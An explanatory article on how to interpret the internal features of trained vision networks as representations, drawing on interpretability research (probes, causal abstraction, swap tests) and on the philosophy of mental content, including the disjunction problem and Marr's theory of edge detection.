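# How to interpret the internal features of trained vision networks as representations

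## What it means for part of a vision network to represent something

A vision network is a computer program that takes a digital image and returns a judgement about it, such as a category ("horse") or an estimate of how far away each surface is. Programmers choose the form of the arithmetic, but they don't write rules for telling a horse from a cow. Instead, a training procedure uses examples to set millions of numerical values. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks have learned and how they work inside, often describe their findings in terms of perception, saying that one part of a network detects curves or that another represents depth. Philosophers of mind have argued since at least the 1970s about what would make such a statement true of a brain. Part of the problem is easier for a network, because anyone with a copy can read every internal number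 exactly, but they still have to work out what those numbers represent, if anything.

### From pixels to activations

An image reaches the program as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness at each point (or three, for red, green and blue). The numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer contains many small calculating elements that researchers call units or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and replaces a negative total with zero:

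a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit receives a 3 × 3 patch of pixels and has a bias of zero and weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. If the pixels in the left and middle columns have brightness 10 and those in the right column have brightness 90, the total is 3 × 90 − 3 × 10 = 240, and the unit is strongly active. A patch of even brightness gives 0. The mirror-image patch has a total of −240, which the last step raises to 0. The unit therefore responds to a vertical boundary with the brighter side on the right.

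A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The result is a map of activations, which are high wherever the image contains the pattern that the weights detect. The next layer processes these maps in the same way. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, unit by unit and traced how later layers build on earlier ones. Units that respond to lines feed units that respond to curves, which feed units that respond to circles and spirals. Deeper in the network, units that respond to dog heads combine responses to eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The final layer has one output for each category, and the program converts these outputs into probabilities.

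Training sets the weights, which start out random. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, describes a network by its architecture, the objective function that scores its performance, and the learning rule that changes the weights to improve the score. For a classifier the usual score is a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. L is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The learning rule works out how L would change with a small change in each weight w and moves the weight a short step in the direction that lowers L:

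w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the length of the step. The procedure repeats this over a large collection such as ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The labels apply to whole photographs. No label mentions a curve or a snout, so if a unit comes to respond to snouts, it does so because that response helped to lower the loss, and "snout detector" is a name that a researcher adds afterwards.

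A vision transformer produces the same kind of output differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches and turned every patch into a vector, or list of numbers. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in patches of 16 × 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. The network adds a learned vector to each one to mark the patch's position. Its layers then alternate between an ordinary small network that works on each vector separately and self-attention, which moves information between patches. In self-attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares the query of patch i with the key of patch j by the score qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key. It then converts the scores for patch i into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to patch i's vector.

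A patch in one corner can therefore draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer. In a convolutional network a unit in an early layer receives only its own neighbourhood, and the wider view comes with depth. The convolutional design also builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same wherever it occurs, whereas the transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from the data. This costs it something when data are scarce. On ImageNet alone, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers fell a few percentage points short of convolutional networks of comparable size; after training on 303 million images their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network with the same training collection. Transformers have since become the standard visual component of systems that combine images with language, as Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla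 (2026) note in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*

In either design, the state of a layer with m units is a list of m activations, which can also be treated as a point in an m-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space corresponds to a weighted mixture of units. Interpretability researchers most often attach meanings to single units and directions.

### Vehicle and content

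Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the ink lines are vehicles, and the roads and rivers are part of the content. In a vision network, the candidate vehicles are units, directions and patterns of activity, and the candidate contents are things like edges, curves and dogs.

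Interpretability papers tend to use the word "feature" both for a part of the network and for what that part represents. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) pointed this out in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* by comparing quotations from the field's best-known papers. Olah and colleagues write that "Early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network. Yet when they discuss a unit that responds to both cats and cars, they deny that it responds to "some subtle shared feature", meaning something that cats and cars might have in common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, first use the word for things in the image. They describe an ideal classifier in which a neuron would fire "only in the presence of a specific visual feature", such as the colour red or a dog snout. A few pages later, they use it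 for part of the network when they write that curve detectors turn up reliably in good vision models "and so are a feature".

Elhage and colleagues recognized that "feature" was hard to define. They considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can interpret, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They worked with the last but advised against settling on a definition too early. Usage still varies. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats features as abstractions that capture internal properties of the model. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input data and calls the direction that encodes it a "feature vector". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things the word may denote,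 and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

The remedy is to keep "feature" for the vehicle and to call whatever belongs to the image or scene a property. This separates two research questions that need different evidence. Whether a network stores "dog" in one unit or in a direction spread over five hundred is a question about vehicles. Answering it does not settle the question of content, which is whether the thing stored is "dog" or merely "fluffy animal". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people in machine learning tend to call any intermediate pattern of activity a "representation". In that looser sense every layer trivially contains representations, so using the word for a pattern does not imply anything about its content.

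### Carrying information is not enough

The simplest proposal is that a state represents a property by carrying statistical information about it. A state carries information about a property when knowing the state improves one's guess about the property. Suppose a tenth of all photographs show horses, but four fifths of those that activate a certain unit do. The unit's activity then carries information about horses. Neuroscientists often work with a similar idea. According to Poldrack, they commonly take a neuron to represent the stimuli that make it fire most strongly and selectively.

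However, carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. A unit that is active for horses also carries information about riders, fences, grass and daylight, because these often appear with horses in photographs. Each layer computes its activations from the pixels alone, so by the data processing inequality, no layer can carry more information about horses than the raw image does. If carrying information were enough, the pixels would represent horses at least as well as anything in the network.

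Probes have the same problem. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal activity, and its success shows only that the property is decodable there. Brain imaging offers a parallel. One region on the underside of the temporal lobe responds more to faces than to other objects, and many neuroscientists call it the fusiform face area. Poldrack recounts that researchers in 2001 used its activity to tell cats, scissors and chairs apart with high accuracy. It would be odd to conclude from this alone that the region represents scissors, because the rest of the brain may not use the differences in activity that let an outside observer tell these objects apart.

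Definitions of representation therefore commonly also require that the system use the information. Williams and colleagues define representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about external things and so drive appropriate behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes a similar condition in its definition of a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has causal relevance to it. Researchers usually test for use with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the internal activity and look for changes downstream. If suppressing a supposed horse feature does not affect the output "horse", the information was present but not used, at least for that output.

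A second gap is that statistical relations do not account for error. Philosophers distinguish natural meaning, in which smoke means fire or spots mean measles, from the kind of meaning that sentences and thoughts have. Smoke does not naturally mean fire if there was no fire, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is well and is simply false. Representations have the second kind of meaning, so they can misrepresent, which means their content can be false of the case at hand. When the horse unit becomes active for a cow, the correlation between its activity and horses weakens slightly, but nothing in that correlation makes the activation an error.

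### The disjunction problem

Suppose a unit is active for horses and also for cows at night, when only their outline shows. The unit could mean "horse" and misrepresent the cows, or it could mean "horse or cow at night" and never misrepresent anything. This difficulty is called the disjunction problem, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a state caused by dogs and, in poor light, also by foxes.

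More information about when the unit is active does not settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 100 show horses and 20 show cows at night, and the unit is active for 90 of the horses, 18 of the night-time cows and nothing else. Activity then raises the probability of a horse from 10% to 83% (90 out of 108), and that of "horse or cow at night" from 12% to 100%. If a unit represents whatever its activity indicates most reliably, this unit represents the disjunction. The same holds for every other unit, since any apparent error can be added to the content as another alternative. Interventions do not distinguish the two readings either, since on either one, suppressing the unit should lower the "horse" output for both kinds of animal.

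A real example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that activate the unit as strongly as possible, and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in them. They concluded that the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, rather than a cat detector that responds to cars by mistake. That conclusion is reasonable because nothing in a car front resembles a whisker. The same reasoning does not apply to a dog unit that responds to a fox, because the fox activates it through the same ears and snout that a dog does. This response fits two interpretations equally well: the unit represents "dog" and is wrong about the fox, or it represents "animal with pointed ears and a snout" and is right. The same choice arises in language models, where the title *When the Coffee Feature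 Activates on Coffins* (2026) already assumes that the feature is about coffee.

Rival contents can come from the steps of a causal chain as well as from disjunctions. Dogs cause activity in the visual system through light on the retina, so this activity might mean "dog" or "retinal image of a dog". For a network, the corresponding rival is a pattern of pixels, which is a serious candidate because the network has only ever received pixels as input.

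One of the oldest replies to these puzzles is that only causes operating in normal conditions (good light, a sensible distance and no obstructions) fix the content. Foxes in fog then no longer count, and the state means "dog". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several objections. The retinal image is also present in normal conditions, so it remains a candidate for the content. Normal conditions also don't settle whether the state means "dog" or "dog in good light". Even if it does mean "dog" in good light, a further explanation is needed for why it still means "dog" in poor light. Other theories appeal to functions, the history of learning or relations among causal laws, but none is generally accepted.

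### Marr's levels and three open questions

Much of the debate about content in vision goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. At the level of computational theory, one explains what the device computes and why. The register adds because addition is the operation defined by the rules we want a bill to follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the bill, and a refund should cancel a purchase. At the level of representation and algorithm, the register might use Arabic numerals and add the smallest digits first, carrying where necessary. The level of implementation covers the wires and transistors, though a child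 with a pencil can run the same algorithm without them. Each level only loosely constrains the others. By a representation Marr means a formal system that makes certain information explicit, always at the expense of other information. The numeral "37" makes explicit how a number divides into tens, while the binary "100101" makes explicit how it divides into powers of two. A late layer of a vision network can therefore be more useful than the pixels without containing any new information about the scene, because it can make useful information explicit.

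Researchers know a trained network's implementation completely, and they know its objective function because they wrote it. The statement that a unit detects curves describes a level between these two, which nobody designed. Whether such a statement is true depends on the answers to three questions.

One question is whether the network processes information at all. The formula for a unit's activation completely describes what the unit does mathematically, without any reference to curves or horses. Marr's scheme applies to machines that use symbols to stand for things, so applying it to a machine assumes that the machine does this. A cash register plausibly does, given what shopkeepers use it for. A network with random weights does the same sort of arithmetic as a trained one, but it is much less clear that it does anything more than arithmetic.

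If a network does process information, something must still determine what each feature represents, such as whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night". In his treatment of edge detection, Marr assigned contents by assuming that the visual system succeeds at seeing. Some philosophers instead appeal to the function that selection or learning has given a state. Both approaches rely on circumstances in which the system works as it should, and researchers disagree about which circumstances those are for a network.

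The remaining question is whether a feature keeps its content when the images change. The training distribution is the statistical make-up of the images from which a network learned, and a distribution shift is any difference between that make-up and that of the images it is given later. Suppose every training photograph was taken in daytime, and a feature that means "horse" in those photographs also responds to a cow at night, as in the old objection about failing light. The feature may still mean "horse" in the dark, in which case its activity misrepresents the cow. Or training may have fixed its content for daylight images only, in which case the feature does not misrepresent the cow, and the person who still reads its activity as "horse" is mistaken.

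## Adding machines and untrained networks: when a device processes information

A cash register adds prices using only physical states, such as voltages, that cause other physical states. In *How to think about mental content*, the philosopher Frances Egan (2013) says that for such a device to be an adder, there must be a mapping from its types of physical state to numbers. Under this mapping, whenever the device goes into the state mapped to n and then the state mapped to m, this causes it to go into the state mapped to n + m. The physical states are the vehicles, and the numbers are their contents.

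One could try to treat a vision network the same way, by mapping its activations to edges, snouts and horses and checking that the transitions between layers make sense under the mapping. The problem, as Egan remarks, is that such mappings are easy to find.

### Why a mapping is not enough

Suppose a stone lies in the sun and warms from 15 to 16 to 17 degrees. If we map 15 degrees to 2, 16 to 3 and 17 to 5, the stone has added 2 and 3. If we map the same temperatures to 4, 6 and 24, it has multiplied 4 by 6. Philosophers call this kind of argument a triviality argument, because it threatens to make it trivially true that an object computes something. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) published the best-known versions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that these arguments assumed that a computation is a single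 sequence of overall states and that almost any mapping is acceptable. On those assumptions, an object that passes through enough different states carries out any computation we choose.

The stone's mapping covers only what happened on one afternoon. A real adder would go into the state for 6 if it received 2 and 4 instead of 2 and 3, but nothing comparable is true of the stone. The stone also has no separate part for each number, so nobody could change one addend without changing the other. The philosopher David Chalmers replied to the triviality arguments in the 1990s by building both requirements into the definition. Under his definition, a computation's state is a list of components, each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the parts must match the computation's rules. Whether a device meets this standard depends on what would happen if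 somebody changed its parts.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

Causal abstraction is a precise version of the same idea, which interpretability researchers now apply to networks. It compares two causal models. The low-level model L is the network itself, with its activations and the formulas that connect them, and the high-level model H is an algorithm with a few variables. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

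τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a network that sums three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, stores the result at some location, and then adds c. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity at that location, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activity there with the recorded activity, and runs the later layers. If the location holds a + b, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention.

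A single swap proves little. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is larger by 3 than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if the location held b + c or a + c. Recording the activity from (4, 5, 9) instead would separate these hypotheses:

| What the location holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) with activity from (4, 5, 6) | Output for (1, 2, 3) with activity from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
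| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| nothing the later layers use | 6 | 6 |

The hypothesis therefore has to predict the output for every pair of inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs, that makes a million swaps.

A probe cannot replace this test. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, and has three internal units. Unit 1 holds a + b, unit 2 holds a + b + c and unit 3 holds c, but the output copies unit 2. A probe reads a + b off unit 1 without error. But setting unit 1 to 9 while the network processes (1, 2, 3) leaves the output at 6, because nothing downstream depends on that unit.

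Larger networks fit such hypotheses less neatly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it summed three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. In each layer, they searched for directions in activation space that passed the swap test for a given intermediate value. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers passed more swaps than the sum of any other pair, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has no access to the third when it processes the second. Even this sum never passed every swap. Pîslar and colleagues point out that a score such as 70% is hard to interpret, since the proposed algorithm might be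 mostly right or completely misleading. They got better scores by assuming that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

### How much re-description to allow

The result of a swap test also depends on what counts as a part of the network. Trained networks tend to spread one variable over many units, so researchers usually allow a translation, which describes a layer's activity in new coordinates before the swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that had learned to report whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed, rather than one of each. No group of units corresponded to "the left pair matches", but a variable that did appeared after a rotation of the activation space.

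More permissive translations bring the triviality problem back. In the tiny adder whose first unit does nothing, we can treat unit 1 as one variable and unit 2 minus unit 1, which always equals c, as a second. Setting a + b to 9 while leaving c at 3 then means putting 9 into unit 1 and 12 into unit 2. The output becomes 12, and the adder passes the test it failed before. Geiger, Harding and Icard construct a logic circuit with the same peculiarity, and acknowledge a strong intuition that the circuit does not really carry out the algorithm.

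*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, if a network and an algorithm solve the same task, some translation makes the network pass every swap test in which the swapped values come from real inputs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as digital images are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. It also assumes that every layer preserves all the information in the input and has some state that would produce each possible output. The result holds because a layer that preserves the whole input also determines every intermediate value of every algorithm. A sufficiently complicated translation can therefore do the computing that the researcher attributes to the network.

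This is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, since the match holds under intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard are nonetheless inclined to accept such matches as genuine implementations. Each match shows how to control the network variable by variable, and on a widely held view of causal explanation, a good explanation provides this kind of control. But they think these matches lack predictive power. If a child uses a general procedure to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A translation fitted to a fixed set of inputs may fail on a new one, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not guarantee that the translation will generalize.

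### Information, use and error

Causal structure alone does not settle what a device's states are about. The same adder could total prices, distances or goals. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three conditions under which a pattern of activity represents a property of the inputs:

- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
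- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activity to misrepresent the property.

Harding takes these from existing theories in the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks, because philosophers still disagree about the details. She adds a way to test each of them in a network.

Probes test for information. The information that activity h carries about a property Z is

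I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activity. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so it sets a minimum for the information. If half of all photographs show a horse, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about horses.

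To test whether the network uses this information, an intervention has to erase it and leave the activity otherwise unchanged. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so Harding proposes erasing it for every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, such as every successful linear probe. The intervention may also remove other information. If erasing "horse" also erases "grass", the drop in accuracy may come from losing "grass".

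A state misrepresents the input if it leads later layers to process the input as if it had a property it lacks, which usually makes the output worse. The swap in the three-number network produces this kind of error deliberately. The state stands for 9, although the first two inputs sum to 3, and the output is too high by the same amount, at 12 instead of 6.

Some accounts leave out this last condition, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) requires that a state carry information, that the system be able to exploit it, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman omits misrepresentation because a representation alone explains neither success nor failure. Someone who always aligns a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map.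 *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the condition as redundant for its purposes. Yetman's example shows that bad behaviour does not prove a representation false. But Harding's condition requires the capacity to be wrong, and the example does not show that something could be a map if it couldn't be wrong about the streets.

A simple device can meet all of these conditions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. Its sensor carries information about the room, the heating switch uses that information, and direct sunlight on the sensor can make the reading wrong.

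### Networks with random weights

An untrained network is a good test of these criteria because it has not learned anything. When a photograph passes through the early layers of an image classifier with random weights, the layers scramble the pixels but discard little information if they are wide enough. A powerful probe can then learn to extract from the scrambled activity much of what it could have extracted from the photograph. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely preserves all information about its input, assuming exact arithmetic.

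Researchers use control tasks to check how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. They give each type of item an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. Geiger and colleagues used this control on BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge logical relations between sentences. Probes for relations between individual nouns, verbs or adjectives were nearly 100% accurate at almost every location in the network, but selectivity was high only in the last few layers. The lower layers probably contain more information about which words are present, which lets a probe memorise the word pairs.

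High selectivity still doesn't imply that the network has learned the property or uses it. For instance, a simple probe that can't memorise arbitrary labels could easily read average brightness from a random mixture of pixels, so a random network would pass the control. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network gives a more relevant baseline, because only the improvement over that copy can be due to training.

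Random networks can also pass swap tests. Sutter and colleagues tried translations of increasing complexity on a small network for comparing pairs, and on Pythia, a family of language models. With the most complex translation, the small network matched the algorithm in over 80% of swaps before any training. The Pythia models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has an internal variable for the order of the names. With a complex translation, randomly initialised Pythia models of every size matched this algorithm in 100% of swaps, although they cannot do the task at all.

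Simple translations did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. The most complex translation was nearly perfect throughout training, so its accuracy did not indicate that the model had learned anything. Yet complex translations do not always succeed in practice. Even their accuracy stayed at about 50% for one algorithm that merely copies the first input before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the translations they trained.

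These experiments did not involve image classifiers, and it is less safe to assume that every layer preserves the whole input in a convolutional network, which shrinks the image through its layers. But the early layers of a classifier with random weights probably preserve nearly all of the input, so a successful probe or a match under an elaborate translation is weak evidence there too.

The case is clearer under Harding's conditions. A random classifier's activity carries information about horses, and changing the activity changes the output. But the network names the right category out of 1,000 only about 0.1% of the time, so there is no performance for the information to support, and the condition of use fails. If someone trains only the final layer, the whole system may classify photographs well above chance and do worse when the information about horses is erased. The random layers then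 satisfy the condition of use, although their own weights have not changed. A temperature sensor's status changes in the same way when an engineer connects it to a heating switch, because whether a state represents something depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it.

### Weak signals and encrypted states

The properties that account for most of the activity in a trained network are not always the ones that matter most to its output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two properties of a string of zeros and ones. One was easy, because a weighted sum of the digits was enough to determine it, and the other was highly non-linear. The network reported both perfectly for strings that were not in its training data, and its output layer had the same kind of task for each. Yet in the last internal layer,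 the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in activity across inputs, while the hard property explained only about 5%.

Most units responded to the easy property. Even units that carried information about the hard property usually varied more with the easy one, so a researcher who named each unit after its strongest response would largely miss half of what the network computes. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, also grouped the inputs by the easy property. The same bias distorted comparisons between networks, making a network trained on both properties look very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one.

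The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first, and whatever they learn first accounts for more of their activity. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a non-linear property in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads its signal over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers. Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually intervene on features they have already found, and these tend to be the prominent ones. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask another's contribution.

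Lampinen and colleagues' most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version works for addition. The owner of the data encrypts 3 and 4 by adding the secret keys 61 and 87, which gives 64 and 91. The computer adds these to get 155 and keeps the last two digits, 55. The owner adds the keys to get 148, keeps the last two digits, 48, and subtracts them from 55 to get 7. Full schemes also handle multiplication and so allow arbitrary calculations. Each intermediate state decrypts to the corresponding step of the original calculation but looks unstructured to anyone without the keys.

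The encrypted adder and the warming stone both need an odd-looking mapping, but the encrypted adder really does add. Its keys fix the mapping before the calculation starts, and the mapping keeps working for numbers that nobody has tried. The stone's mapping was made up afterwards to fit three temperatures. A complex mapping can therefore be legitimate. A rule that allowed only linear translations would exclude many of the artificial matches that Sutter and colleagues found, but it would also imply that a computer working on encrypted data computes nothing. Requiring the mapping to work for new inputs is a better rule. Linear translations remain a sensible first choice in practice. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, and similar computational demands may push learned networks towards simpler formats.

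### Which conditions a trained classifier meets

A trained image classifier carries information about what is in a photograph, and its accuracy shows that it uses some of this information. Finding out what each internal feature contributes requires intervening on that feature. It is less certain that a classifier works through any particular series of steps. Causal structure sometimes accompanies good performance. Geiger and colleagues found only part of the causal structure they were looking for in a language model that scored 88% on their sentence task, and none in a simpler network that scored 46%.

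Opinions differ most about the condition of misrepresentation. At the output, the labels provide a standard, so "horse" is the wrong answer for a photograph of a cow. But people chose those labels, and Harding stipulates the task to avoid the question of whether a network's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. Internal features lack even that standard. In the three-number example, the swapped-in 9 counted as an error only under the hypothesis that the state stood for a + b. Similarly, if a feature responds to horses and to some cows, we need to know what it represents before we can identify its errors. Egan, like Marr, would start by assuming that the system succeeds at its task.

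## Marr's edge filter: assigning content by assuming that vision succeeds

Marr's account of the first steps of vision is a convenient test of that assumption because it starts with a filter that can be written in one line. Nobody disputes the filter's arithmetic, but since 1986 philosophers have argued about what the states built from its output represent. They have proposed boundaries in the world, properties of the image, and numbers, and have also argued that the states represent nothing.

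### From brightness to zero-crossings

The boundary of an object usually appears in an image as a sudden change in brightness. Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, proposed finding such changes with the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is itself changing. On a row of pixels, one can approximate it by adding a pixel's two neighbours and subtracting twice the pixel:

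I(x − 1) − 2I(x) + I(x + 1)

In a row of pixels with brightnesses 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, which continues in the same way at both ends, the second difference is 10 − 20 + 50 = 40 at the third pixel, 10 − 100 + 50 = −40 at the fourth, and 0 everywhere else. Marr and Hildreth call the change of sign between the third and fourth pixels, where the brightness jumps, a zero-crossing. A steady slope such as 10, 20, 30, 40 has no zero-crossings, since its second differences are all 0.

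Fine texture produces unwanted zero-crossings. In a row that alternates between 10 and 12, the second differences alternate between 4 and −4, so there is a zero-crossing between every pair of neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image first removes them. Suppose we replace each pixel with half its own brightness plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The texture becomes a constant 11, which has no zero-crossings. The step becomes 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, with second differences of 10, 10, −10 and −10 at the four middle pixels, so it keeps its one zero-crossing in the same place.

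Marr and Hildreth blur with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve

G(r) = (1/2πσ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

where r is the distance from the centre and σ sets the width. They wanted a blur that confines the image to a narrow range of scales but draws only on nearby points. These aims conflict, because narrowing the range of scales widens the area that the blur must draw on, and the Gaussian is the unique best compromise between them. No single width suits both a soft shadow and a fine scratch, so they apply several filters with different values of σ.

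In a two-dimensional image, a boundary can run in any direction. Instead of taking derivatives in many directions, Marr and Hildreth use the Laplacian, ∇² = ∂²/∂x² + ∂²/∂y², which treats all directions alike. This saves a lot of calculation, but it locates a boundary exactly only if the brightness varies linearly along it. Otherwise the zero-crossing shifts to one side. The blurring and the Laplacian combine into a single filter:

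∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)(1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²)

The filter's graph looks like a Mexican hat, with a centre of one sign surrounded by a ring of the opposite sign. Applying the filter means sliding this pattern of weights over the image, as a convolutional network does with its learned weights, but Marr and Hildreth derived their weights from theory. Because a network unit turns negative totals into zero, a network would need two units to keep both the positive and negative values of the output. Marr thought that the retina has a similar arrangement, with one type of cell for the positive values and another for the negative ones.

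### Natural constraints

A zero-crossing marks a change in the image. Marr avoided calling it an edge because that word suggests a physical boundary, and the same zero-crossing could come from a shadow, the rim of a table, a fold in a cloth or a stripe of paint. But Marr and Hildreth noticed that all these causes have a definite location, so a fold that produces a zero-crossing in a narrow filter should produce one at the same place in somewhat wider filters. They treated zero-crossings that coincide across neighbouring filter sizes as signs of a single physical cause, and built their first description of edges, bars and blobs from them. The rule can fail, for instance when a shadow falls exactly along a painted line, but this is rare.

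Marr called general facts of this kind natural constraints. They let a visual system choose among interpretations that the image alone leaves open. In stereo vision, for example, the system has to work out which point in the left eye's image corresponds to which point in the right eye's. If each eye sees four identical dots, there are 16 possible pairings, of which only four are correct. Morton, in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, explains the two constraints that Marr used to solve this problem:

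- Uniqueness: a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so an item in one image should match at most one item in the other.
- Continuity: matter forms cohesive objects with mostly smooth surfaces, so the shift between the two images should vary smoothly almost everywhere.

A small calculation shows why continuity helps. Suppose random dots fill 10% of the positions in each image and all lie on one flat surface facing the viewer. If we shift one image by the right amount, dots coincide at 10% of positions, whereas with a wrong shift they coincide only by chance, at about 10% × 10% = 1%. A system that looks for large areas with the same shift will therefore find the right shift.

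The rigidity constraint similarly resolves an ambiguity in motion. A film of moving dots is compatible with infinitely many three-dimensional scenes, including ones in which the dots are arranged differently in every frame. The computer scientist Shimon Ullman proved that if the dots belong to a rigid object, three views of four points that don't lie in one plane are enough to fix their arrangement, apart from a mirror reflection in depth. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. Relative to one of the points, the other three have nine coordinates, and the rotations that lead to the second and third views add three unknowns each, for a total of 15. Each view supplies two measured coordinates for each of the three points, so three views give 18 measurements.

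In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, Egan (1992) explains that a constraint is built into a visual mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism succeeds if the constraint is true. A mechanism that relies on objects being rigid therefore doesn't need to contain a statement that they are. In a world of rubbery objects, it would carry out the same calculations and get the shapes wrong.

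### Does the environment fix the content?

In 1986, the philosopher Tyler Burge used natural constraints to argue against individualism, the view that a person's psychological states depend only on what is inside that person. *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision* (Francescotti, 1991) reconstructs the argument as follows. Marr wanted to explain how people detect things around them so reliably, and to do this he had to appeal to facts about the environment. In deciding what each internal state represents, he was guided by what the visual system reliably detects. Burge calls a theory of this kind "success-oriented".

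Burge then imagines two physically identical individuals who live in worlds with different visual regularities. An internal state that boundaries normally cause in one world normally has a different cause in the other, and both individuals get around successfully. According to Burge, Marr's method would assign the state a different content in each individual. If so, the environment helps determine the content.

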